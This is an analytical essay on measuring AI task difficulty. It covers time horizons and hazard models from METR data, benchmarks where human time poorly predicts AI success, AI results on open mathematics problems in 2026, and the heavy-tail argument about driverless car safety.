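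### What repeated runs reveal

Running an agent several times on the same task can separate luck from hidden difficulty. If difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, an agent that has succeeded once on a task is more likely to succeed on it again than on another task of that length.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that, in METR's data, all of an AI's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If only task length mattered and runs were independent, this should have happened in about 60% of cases. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length do not fully explain the gap, so the paper's best model also lets each AI have strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks. A task can therefore be hard for one AI and easy for another that is equally capable overall.

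Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used an exam model to estimate how much the 80% horizon is affected by hidden differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. Across models, the gap was about tenfold. When an agent already succeeds 80% of the time, an unusually hard task can lower its average far more than an unusually easy one can raise it.

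Moss also concluded that METR's published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, but that claim is much weaker. In the comments, METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, including the unusually hard ones, so the slope already reflects much of the variation in difficulty. Moss agreed that it was wrong to say METR measures only typical tasks. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry suspected that Moss's model treats errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

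Repeated runs can also help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If each task has a constant hazard λ, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed is (e^(−λt))² = e^(−2λt), the same as the chance of one success on a task twice as long. This holds after averaging over tasks with different hazards. So with constant hazards, an agent should pass one-hour tasks twice in a row exactly as often as it passes two-hour tasks once. In Zhao's general model, the task length that matches two one-hour successes is 2^(1/k) hours, which is 1.4 hours if k = 2 (a rising hazard) and 2.4 hours if k = 0.8 (a falling hazard).

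When Zhao applied this test to METR's runs, the matching lengths were mostly well below double. Zhao estimated k for the strongest models at 2.2 to 4.1 on the older suite and 1.3 to 2.8 on the current one. The 95% intervals excluded a constant hazard for all five models on the older suite and nine of ten on the current one. Zhao's main analyses gave no significant evidence of the falling hazard that the Weibull fits had suggested.

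But a k above 1 shows that hazards rise within tasks only under several assumptions:

- Runs on the same task must be independent once we know its difficulty. A shared fault in the testing system would make runs agree and raise k. Using only pairs of runs that METR launched at different times, the result held for all five models on the older suite but for only three of the five that Zhao could test on the current one.
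- Hidden difficulty must be distributed in the same way among short and long tasks.
- METR's curve must have the right shape.
- The first hour of a ten-hour task must be as hard as a separate one-hour task.

The result also depends on where the task lengths come from. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed, it held for three of the five models on the older suite and none of the ten on the current one.

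### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the last assumption with arithmetic chains. The model gets a starting number and two lists. It computes each new number by multiplying the previous one by an entry from the first list and adding an entry from the second. A 24-step chain is the first half of a 48-step chain.

The assumption failed in all five comparisons, as the models got the same early steps right less often when the task was longer. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task continued to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. In three more comparisons, the same model's success rate dropped by 14, 13 and 9.5 points. For gpt-oss-20b, which attempted chains of 48 and 96 steps, the drop on the first 48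 steps was 31.5 points.

The longer lists were the largest cause of the drop in accuracy. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B lists of 48 entries but asked for only the first 24 answers, most of the drop remained, although the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short chain.

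The hazard also rose within the chains. If it had never risen on average, the share of runs completing all 48 steps would have been at least the average of the squared success rate at step 24. In the first experiment, the actual share was about 50 percentage points below that minimum. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it does not depend on the first steps being equally hard in short and long tasks.

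The experiments show how METR's data could be misread, although two small models doing arithmetic are weak evidence about agents working on software. If making a task longer makes even its early steps harder, success falls more steeply with length, which looks like a hazard that rises during the task. Zhao proved that final success or failure is usually not enough to tell these two explanations apart. Evaluators could tell them apart by building short tasks into longer ones and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

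### Far above and below the horizon

The success curves agree at the horizon and diverge on either side of it.

| Task length ÷ 50% horizon | Constant hazard | METR's curve, β = 1 | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 94% | 96% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 91% | 80% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 20% | 6% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 1% | 6% | 0.002% |

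An agent with a constant hazard almost never succeeds at tasks ten times as long as its horizon, while an agent whose curve has a β of 0.6, roughly the slope for Claude Opus 4.6, succeeds at a fifth of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, that 20% is an extrapolation, because ten times its horizon is about 110 hours and METR's longest tasks take about 30. METR's data does cover tasks of about an hour, a tenth of the model's horizon, and on the fitted curve Claude Opus 4.6 fails a fifth of them.

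An agent's average success rate at a given task length doesn't show how much its chances vary between tasks. If β is 0.6 and each task has its own constant hazard, then at ten times the horizon the agent has a better-than-even chance on about 19% of tasks and less than a 1% chance on 55%. At a tenth of the horizon, it is more likely to fail than succeed on about 15% of tasks, and at a hundredth, on about 4%. If hazards rise within tasks, as Zhao's estimates suggest, the same average success curve requires an even sharper split between tasks the agent nearly always passes and tasks it nearly always fails.

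Retrying helps much less when difficulty is this uneven. If the agent had an independent 20% chance on each attempt at every task ten times as long as its horizon, and a checker could recognise success, ten attempts would solve 89% of those tasks. With the mixture of constant hazards, ten attempts would solve only about 37%.

*SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of simulated business work, shows a similar spread when it measures tasks by workload size instead of human time. At the largest of its five sizes, three of the five models completed more than half of the tasks in two business settings, while all five failed every task in two others. Agents can therefore already complete some very large tasks, but an agent that can do so may still fail much shorter ones.

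## Is what is hard for people also hard for AI?

The tail of human working times matches the tail of difficulty for AI only if AI tends to fail the tasks that take people longest. The previous section covered hidden differences between tasks of equal length, mostly within METR's software suite. In other kinds of work, a task's length can be a much worse guide to how hard it is for AI.

### Where human time predicts AI success

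The link between human and AI difficulty is strongest in software and mathematics. For a typical model on METR's suite, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a tenfold increase multiplies them by about 7. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* confirms that the time a task takes people is a good predictor of AI failure across the suite, although it predicts little between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks.

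*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* compares 3,840 AI attempts at 50 computational maths problems with the times of the five fastest human solvers. AI failed more often on problems that took people longer. The number of tokens (small chunks of text) that a model generated per correct answer grew roughly as human time to the power b, and b was below 1 for 20 of 25 model set-ups. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long needed about 4.4 times as many tokens. These results did not support the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that the search an AI needs grows much faster with difficulty than the search a person needs. However, the fits used only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so they are weak evidence about the hardest ones.

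METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, maths contests and programming, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. For using websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Horizons for driving grew more slowly. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

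These trends are weaker evidence than they appear that human time measures how hard a task is for AI. METR left out benchmarks on which length barely predicted success. Where a benchmark published only overall scores, METR could not measure how success varied with length, so it assumed the average slope from its own suite. The trends show that AI is improving quickly in many fields, but not that length is what makes tasks hard in all of them.

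### Where length hardly matters

Video is one of the exceptions. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. The price of freelance programming jobs also did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do them.

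The most extensive evidence against using human time as a measure of difficulty for AI comes from a workplace survey by Mertens and colleagues. They had GPT-5 write self-contained examples of tasks from the O*NET database, each about 150 words long. Then 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in up to 700 words. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that they came from AI. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits.

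Models succeeded in 60% of the 60,845 ratings, and a tenfold increase in task length reduced the log-odds of success by only 0.27. The table shows how the success rate of a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks at a given length would change with task length under different slopes.

| Tasks | Fall in log-odds per tenfold increase in length | Success on tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, average for one model | 2.0 | 17% |
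| METR's suite, as re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 1.08 | 34% |
| Personal care and service work | 0.39 | 50% |
| Computer and mathematical work | 0.29 | 53% |
| All workplace tasks | 0.27 | 53% |

Personal care had the steepest slope of the 22 job families. In about half the families, the slope was too small to distinguish from zero. The slope for computer and mathematical work was also far below METR's, so the subject of the tasks can't explain the difference.

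Mertens and colleagues call a steep curve a "crashing wave" because AI goes quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to completing nearly all of them. They call a flat curve a "rising tide" because AI improves on tasks of every length at once. Newer models raised the whole curve without changing its slope. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. If the trend continues, success rates on most of the tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030.

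The time horizon is almost meaningless when the curve is this flat. The fitted curve for all models gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of about three seconds. On that curve, models fail about a quarter of one-minute tasks and 45% of 17-hour tasks. A small rise in the curve also lengthens the horizon a lot, which is why the horizon in this survey doubled every 2.7 months. The researchers therefore prefer to track success rates.

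They tested several explanations for the gap with METR:

- Removing METR's shortest tasks reduced its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99.
- Errors in workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap.
- Pooling models of different ability could also flatten it, but the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper.

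Their preferred explanation is that METR's tasks are fairly deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug, whereas workplace tasks are often open-ended and draw on a wider mix of skills. They also suggest a model in which one fatal error ruins a task, as in Ord's. If the number of dependent steps grows with task length T as T^γ, the curve's slope is γ/σ, where σ is the spread, on a logarithmic scale, in the number of steps the AI can manage. The curve is therefore flat if longer tasks have few extra dependent steps or if σ is large, which large hidden differences in difficulty would cause.

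The survey's format probably matters too. A worker may say a task takes a week, but a 700-word answer to a 150-word prompt is rarely a week's work. The survey also excluded tasks that require opening files, using software or talking repeatedly to other people, and long projects often involve all three. Random differences in how strictly workers rated the answers would flatten the curve further. The result is good evidence about written answers to self-contained requests, but weak evidence that AI can handle long projects nearly as well as short ones.

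### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, directly tests AI agents on longer work. Its 108 tasks require operating a computer, for example to file an expenses claim using emails, bank records and an old report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The researchers compared each task's estimated human time with the average partial score of five models from the first half of 2026. They called a task easy for agents if that average was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

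| Time for a skilled person | Easy for agents | Hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | not stated | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | not stated | 76.3% |

The share of tasks that were hard for agents still rose with the time people needed, and no model in the comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. But few of the short tasks were easy for agents. In one booking task, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person can close it easily, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the close button used to be.

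The figures for short tasks are very uncertain because they may come from only nine tasks. They are all exact ninths, and groups of 9, 61 and 38 tasks would reproduce all the published shares. If the short group does contain nine tasks, the 11.1% represents a single task, and the true share could be anything from almost zero to nearly half.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a larger set of easy questions, with 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. One question asks how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The original question in each group took people about a minute, and at least three of four people got it right. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times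 each.

The drop is smaller than random errors would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in about 70% of the groups, but it did so in 92%. Most of its errors were on about eleven questions that it got wrong nearly every time, so letting it try again would seldom help.

Visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort improved its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but by only 3 on vision questions.

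Kelly and colleagues also found that people tended to be more accurate on the types of question where models were less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. This pattern may be partly due to how the researchers selected questions, since they kept only those that at least one model had failed. To find logic questions that a model would fail, they probably had to write harder ones than they did for counting, and people would do worse on those too.

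Results from other visual tests differ on how common such failures are. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes 518 questions about images that at least 85% of participants answered correctly. Of these, 261 were answered correctly by all eleven strong models, and only two were missed by nine or more. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), 16% of 2,876 questions were not solved by any of eight models in three tries each. For counting questions, the figure was 62%. These results predate the addition of GPT-6 Astra to the benchmark. The two tests use different kinds of questions, so neither gives a general rate, but *HumanVQA* suggests that models often fail on different easy questions.

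A short task can also be hard because the AI lacks information. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, gives the example of an email following up on a conversation. A person can write it in a few minutes, but an AI that doesn't know what was said cannot do it well. Those few minutes don't include the months the person spent learning about the project and the people involved.

### Better measures than time

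The mathematician Daniel Litt rejects solving time as a measure of difficulty even within mathematics. In an interview with Epoch AI, he cited the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the best students have about an hour and a half per problem. Many professional mathematicians would take longer, because they are less motivated by contests and would explore more widely. Contest problems use a limited set of techniques, while a research problem might need any technique. The time a problem takes therefore depends on who tries it, as it did for the fixes to METR's own code.

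Litt suggested judging difficulty afterwards from the structure of the proof, but warned that this makes it tempting to call a problem easy once an AI has solved it. This method also cannot help with forecasts, which depend on the difficulty of unsolved problems. Litt still used human time to describe AI's main weakness at the time of the interview, saying it could not do work that takes a person six months. The Project Euler results suggest that human time is a useful measure when the problems are similar and the solvers are experts. Litt's objection applies more strongly to research problems, where nobody knows in advance which skills a solution will need.

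One possible improvement is to record other features of a task as well as its length. METR lists 16 features that make real work different from a benchmark, such as an environment that changes during the task or a result that no program can grade. A task's *messiness score* is the number of these features it has. The score is easy to calculate, but giving every feature one point is crude, because a changing screen might be enough to make an agent fail while several other features together might make little difference.

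*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested about 25 task features, one at a time, to see whether they explained why four strong models did better or worse than their success curves predicted. GPT-5.4 explored each of METR's longer tasks and judged, for example, whether it resembled common training tasks, whether an agent could easily check its progress, and whether it required new ideas. Only one feature, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, was statistically significant in the expected direction, and only barely, on one of three measures. This is weak evidence against using features in general, because METR's tasks are all software tasks that a program can grade, so they vary little in many of the ways that might matter.

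But the results of Kelly and colleagues suggest that a list of general features can miss what makes a question hard for a model. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail its close variants. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants had 11 wrong answers combined. All four had the same logic and were meant to be equally hard, so a list of general features would have predicted similar results for all of them.

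Researchers could also measure the combined cost of the human and AI labour needed to finish a task, which would let people work with AI agents as they normally do. But this cost would fall as AI improved, so forecasters would need to keep updating it. Any additional measure of difficulty also makes the tail harder to estimate. Data on human work give a rough idea of how many jobs take a week, but nobody knows how common each combination of eight or ten features is.

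*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* proposes checking any measure by plotting it against item difficulty, as Liu and colleagues did with human time. If the points rise steadily and stay close to a line, the measure is useful over the range plotted. The plot can't show whether the line continues to tasks no AI has completed.

### A tail of short tasks

Suppose that a task's difficulty for an AI is its length multiplied by a hidden factor that doesn't depend on length. The product's tail is at least as heavy as that of either part, so if the hidden factor is heavy-tailed, AI difficulty is too, even if no task takes more than a few thousand hours. Many of the hardest tasks for AI would then be short ones. For example, the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra almost always fails take people very little time, but they are in the extreme tail when difficulty is measured by the number of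 attempts the model needs to succeed. Even a very large survey of how long tasks take people wouldn't identify these questions as hard for AI.

This tail may shrink quickly. In 2025, the best AI scored a little over 40% on the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes, according to Epoch AI. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a corrected version. Consistency on *Humanity's First Exam* rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Fable 5.2. But such gains can overstate how fast the tail is shrinking when researchers choose questions that earlier models failed. Later models will tend to do better on those questions partly because some of the original failures were bad luck or peculiar to the earlier models. The later models may also have new weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't test. Measuring this tail would require a random sample of ordinary short tasks, with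 many attempts at each.

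## What happened when AI met the hardest cases in mathematics and driving?

Most benchmarks leave out unsolved problems, so they can't show how AI does on them. Open problems in mathematics partly fill that gap. In driving, the hard cases are rare situations that a car may meet only once in millions of miles. In both fields, people expected the hard cases to hold AI back for a long time. In 2026, AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, while driverless cars with a good overall safety record still drove into a closed construction zone.

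### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), so the model got a result on 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. The model solved special cases of another 27% of the 372. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

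Forty-two percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to change the overall conclusion.

Experts had thought some of the results were out of reach. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The mathematician Tim Santens had considered such a result "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the much stronger Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the non-trivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

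djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted results from all sources. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most, 32 had fallen in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. AI was not just refuting conjectures that a single counterexample could settle. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

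### How much did a solution cost?

The average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A month earlier, the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. If all 10,000 ran the whole time, they used 880,000 agent-hours, nearly 300,000 times the October average.

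The true spread is probably smaller, because an agent-hour may use less computing than an hour of ChatGPT Pro, and some agents may not have run for the full 88 hours. Comparing dollar costs avoids this problem, though the figures are rough. Leech and colleagues guess that an average October result cost between $100 and $1,000. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If "millions" means $1 million to $10 million, the ratio is between 1,000 and 100,000. Even the low end is well above the factor of 150 between the median and longest tasks in GDPval.

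The three-hour average also limits how hard the hardest October results can have been. If it is a mean over all 372 problems, the total was about 1,100 hours, and a single 1,000-hour problem would have taken up most of it. Leech and colleagues infer that the zeta-function result needed far more than three hours, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to produce it. The other results may therefore have taken less time than the average suggests.

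The Navier–Stokes figure is what OpenAI spent, and a better-organised search might have found the proof for much less. The agents worked in groups on different approaches, and OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between them.

### The unsolved problems have no known cost

These averages cover only the problems on which the model got a result. For the other 3,600 or so, we know only that any solution would take more computing than OpenAI used. Some might need six hours, others six million, and a few may have no proof. The data are therefore censored, like METR's times for tasks that nobody finished. They give one rough point on the survival curve, with about 91% of problems still unsolved after a few hours' computing. A lognormal, a power law and a truncated tail can all pass through that point.

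OpenAI's earlier release in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented selected results on problems that had seen no major progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) understood the cost to be under $2,000 per problem, but pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Solving ten of 20 attempted problems would suggest a much thinner tail of difficulty than solving ten of 2,000.

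Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports failures as well as successes. Bloom, who runs a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, chose 68 conjectures that seemed to be among the hardest and most interesting still open in August 2026. Five AI models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and had to write their proofs in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

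Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. The table covers the 61 conjectures for which they reported repeated attempts.

| Conjectures | Attempts | Successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | $47 to $271 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | $363 to $1,384 |
| 56 | 172 | 0 | unknown |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $330 each on average. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. That is more than a hundred times the average cost of a successful attempt, so counting only the successes would greatly understate the cost of solving a conjecture.

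Like GPT-5 on METR's tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved most of the conjectures either almost every time or almost never. This is good evidence that the conjectures differ greatly in difficulty for the model, even though an expert picked them all for being hard. It is weak evidence about the shape of the tail, because the 172 failures could come from problems that need a thousand attempts or from problems the model could never solve. Some failures may also be due to the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean. If Lean's library lacks a standard result, the model must prove that result too, which can take more work than finding the main argument.

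### How long did conjectures stay open before AI?

For most of history, the only measure of a conjecture's difficulty was how long it stayed open. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) dated 144 conjectures from a list on Wikipedia. Mathematicians had settled 60 of them by January 2012, and 84 were still open. An earlier estimate by Arbesman and Courtland had used only 18 problems, all solved, so it left out the hardest cases.

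Hisano and Sornette simulated conjectures that appear at a rate growing by 2% a year, as in their data, and drew each one's time to proof from one of four distributions. They compared the results with the real conjectures that had been open for at least 20 years. An exponential distribution fitted well, with a 1% chance of a solution each year and an average wait of 100 years. So did a lognormal with μ = 4.2 and σ = 1.2. They found no significant difference between the fits and preferred the exponential because it was simpler.

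The two curves have very different tails:

| Years since the conjecture | Still open: exponential | Still open: lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 14% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1.2% |

Few conjectures in the data are old enough to distinguish the models. The data also lack many of the easier cases, because a conjecture that someone proves within a few years seldom becomes famous enough for Wikipedia. Among the conjectures that took longest to solve, about half a dozen fit the exponential model badly.

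Years are also a poor measure of work, because the number of mathematicians has grown. Suppose the effort spent on a conjecture grows by 2% a year, and the chance of solving it is 1% a year. By Reed and Hughes's argument, total effort then follows a power law with index 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, which is heavy enough to have an infinite mean. But Hisano and Sornette found that the number of conjectures grew about as fast as the world's population, which they used as a proxy for the number of mathematicians. If each conjecture therefore got steady attention, total effort would have an exponential tail, as the years do, so the historical record could support either conclusion.

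Hisano and Sornette also estimated a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Their figure matches the chance that a conjecture posed in 1971 would be settled within 53 years, but by 2012 this one had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years. With a constant 1% chance a year, the probability of a solution in the remaining 12 years was only 11%. The lognormal gives 12%, so the lack of a solution by 2024 is almost no evidence about which tail is right.

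AI has raised the rate at which mathematical problems are solved far more than it has clarified how their difficulty is distributed. If 32 of 100 problems are solved in six months, that is equivalent to a constant rate of 77% a year, compared with the 1% that Hisano and Sornette estimated. Their list differed from djbinder's, so the comparison is rough. More importantly, the new rate may not last, because the remaining problems are harder than average.

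### Fame, importance and age are poor measures of difficulty

The most famous open problems are not necessarily the hardest, though fame is some evidence of difficulty, since many people have usually tried a famous problem and failed. An obscure problem may be open only because nobody has looked at it. Adamczewski and Bloom report that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were of this kind, and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But they add that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

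The October results suggest that important problems were, if anything, easier for AI. They include results on 90 (18%) of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 open problems in mathematics* (2026), a list that language models rank by importance. Even if OpenAI posed all 500 to its model, that share is higher than the roughly 8% of other posed problems on which the model got results. Important problems may have more partial results for a model to build on, or OpenAI may have spent more on them. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking does not forecast which problems will be solved next.

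A problem's age is also a poor guide to how much it costs AI to solve. Erdős's conjecture about sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums dates from 1931, and GPT-6 Astra disproved it in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384. The Navier–Stokes question had been open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and cost thousands of times as much to solve as the $405 disproof.

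A problem can also stay open because the people working on it don't know the right technique. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that one of his favourite tricks, from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics, had turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Such problems are hard for a specialist who has never seen the trick, but may be much easier for a model that has read about it. As of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Problems that need an entirely new theory could form a much harder tail, but Epoch AI points out that nobody can identify them until they are solved.

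### Why fixing surprises may not make a car safe

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, has long argued that rare events could cause the usual way of making the cars safe to fail. Engineers drive a car until something goes wrong, fix the cause and drive on. Whether this works depends on how many different things can go wrong.

Koopman (2018) compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen each kind about ten times and can fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, so the same testing reveals only 1% of them. After engineers fix those, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

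A mixture of the two is more realistic and more likely to mislead a forecaster. Suppose half of all surprises come from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones, with the same frequencies as before. The first billion miles of testing removes the common kinds and doubles the distance between surprises, from 1 million miles to 2.02 million. The second billion increases it only to 2.04 million. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first billion miles would have expected the distance to double again.

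If the frequencies follow a power law, progress instead slows gradually, for the same reason that the share of unsolved benchmark problems fell slowly. Suppose engineers fix each kind of surprise the first time it appears, and the number of kinds with frequency near r is proportional to r^(c−2) for small r, where c is between 0 and 1. The surprise rate after M miles of testing is then proportional to M^(−c). With c = 0.1, ten times as much testing reduces the rate by only 21%.

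Koopman's argument shows what would happen if surprises were heavy-tailed, but not that they are. He chose the numbers for illustration and put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on the slide. The position paper summarised in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) likewise warns only that such a tail "could" make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it.

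The examples also assume that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise, but some fixes remove many and others remove none. A car that learns to recognise any closed lane can handle thousands of different closures. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Ordinary things can also combine in confusing ways. A car has to distinguish a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, who is waiting to cross, from a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole, who is directing traffic.

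Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and treats any mistake as proof that the car has met one, unless the equipment was defective. This definition is useful to engineers, but it means that mistakes are not evidence about the tail, because a car could make all its mistakes in a few common situations that its developers had overlooked, and those situations would still count as edge cases.

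### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which runs the best-known driverless taxi service in the United States, analyzed more than 270 million of its driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In July 2023, Philip Koopman told the US Congress that self-driving technology would easily take 5 years, or perhaps 25, to mature (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). About three years later, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

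But on 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

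The low crash rate is strong evidence that driverless cars are no more dangerous than people on average, even if driving has a heavy tail of surprises, but weak evidence that the cars handle rare situations well. Suppose rare situations cause 5% of human drivers' injury crashes and a driverless car is twice as likely as a person to crash in them. If the car had about 92% fewer injury crashes in ordinary driving, it would still have 82% fewer overall. Such a large reduction in ordinary driving is plausible because people often crash when they are tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

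The record also provides little evidence about the worst outcomes. Koopman's comparison of road deaths with lottery odds implies about one death per 97 million miles of ordinary driving, and at that rate human drivers would have had only about three in 270 million miles. In January 2026, before the latest figures, Zipper argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the safety case was still unproven.

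The safety record of driverless cars also depends on human help. When a car is unsure about something, such as the colour of a traffic light, it can ask a remote human assistant. Koopman describes current services as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and thinks the industry has quietly given up on training cars to handle every rare case. The crash rate therefore measures how safe the combination is, and we can't tell from it whether the AI has learned to handle rare cases or people are handling them.

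The November failure is weak evidence of a heavy tail too. Construction closures are common on freeways, so a car that enters one may just be bad at a fairly ordinary task. The failure is better evidence that driverless cars make the same mistake together. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida quotes Koopman on the risk this creates in a power cut or an earthquake. If 98% of cars cope, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 in trouble at the same time. Human drivers vary more, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

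### The hardness of the cases and the cost of getting them wrong

AI's results in mathematics and driving differ partly because mistakes do more harm on the road. A model can fail at a proof thousands of times without hurting anyone, and a checker such as Lean can pick out the attempt that works. A car has to handle each surprise on the first try. If it meets one every million miles and handles 90% of them, it will mishandle about 27 in 270 million miles.

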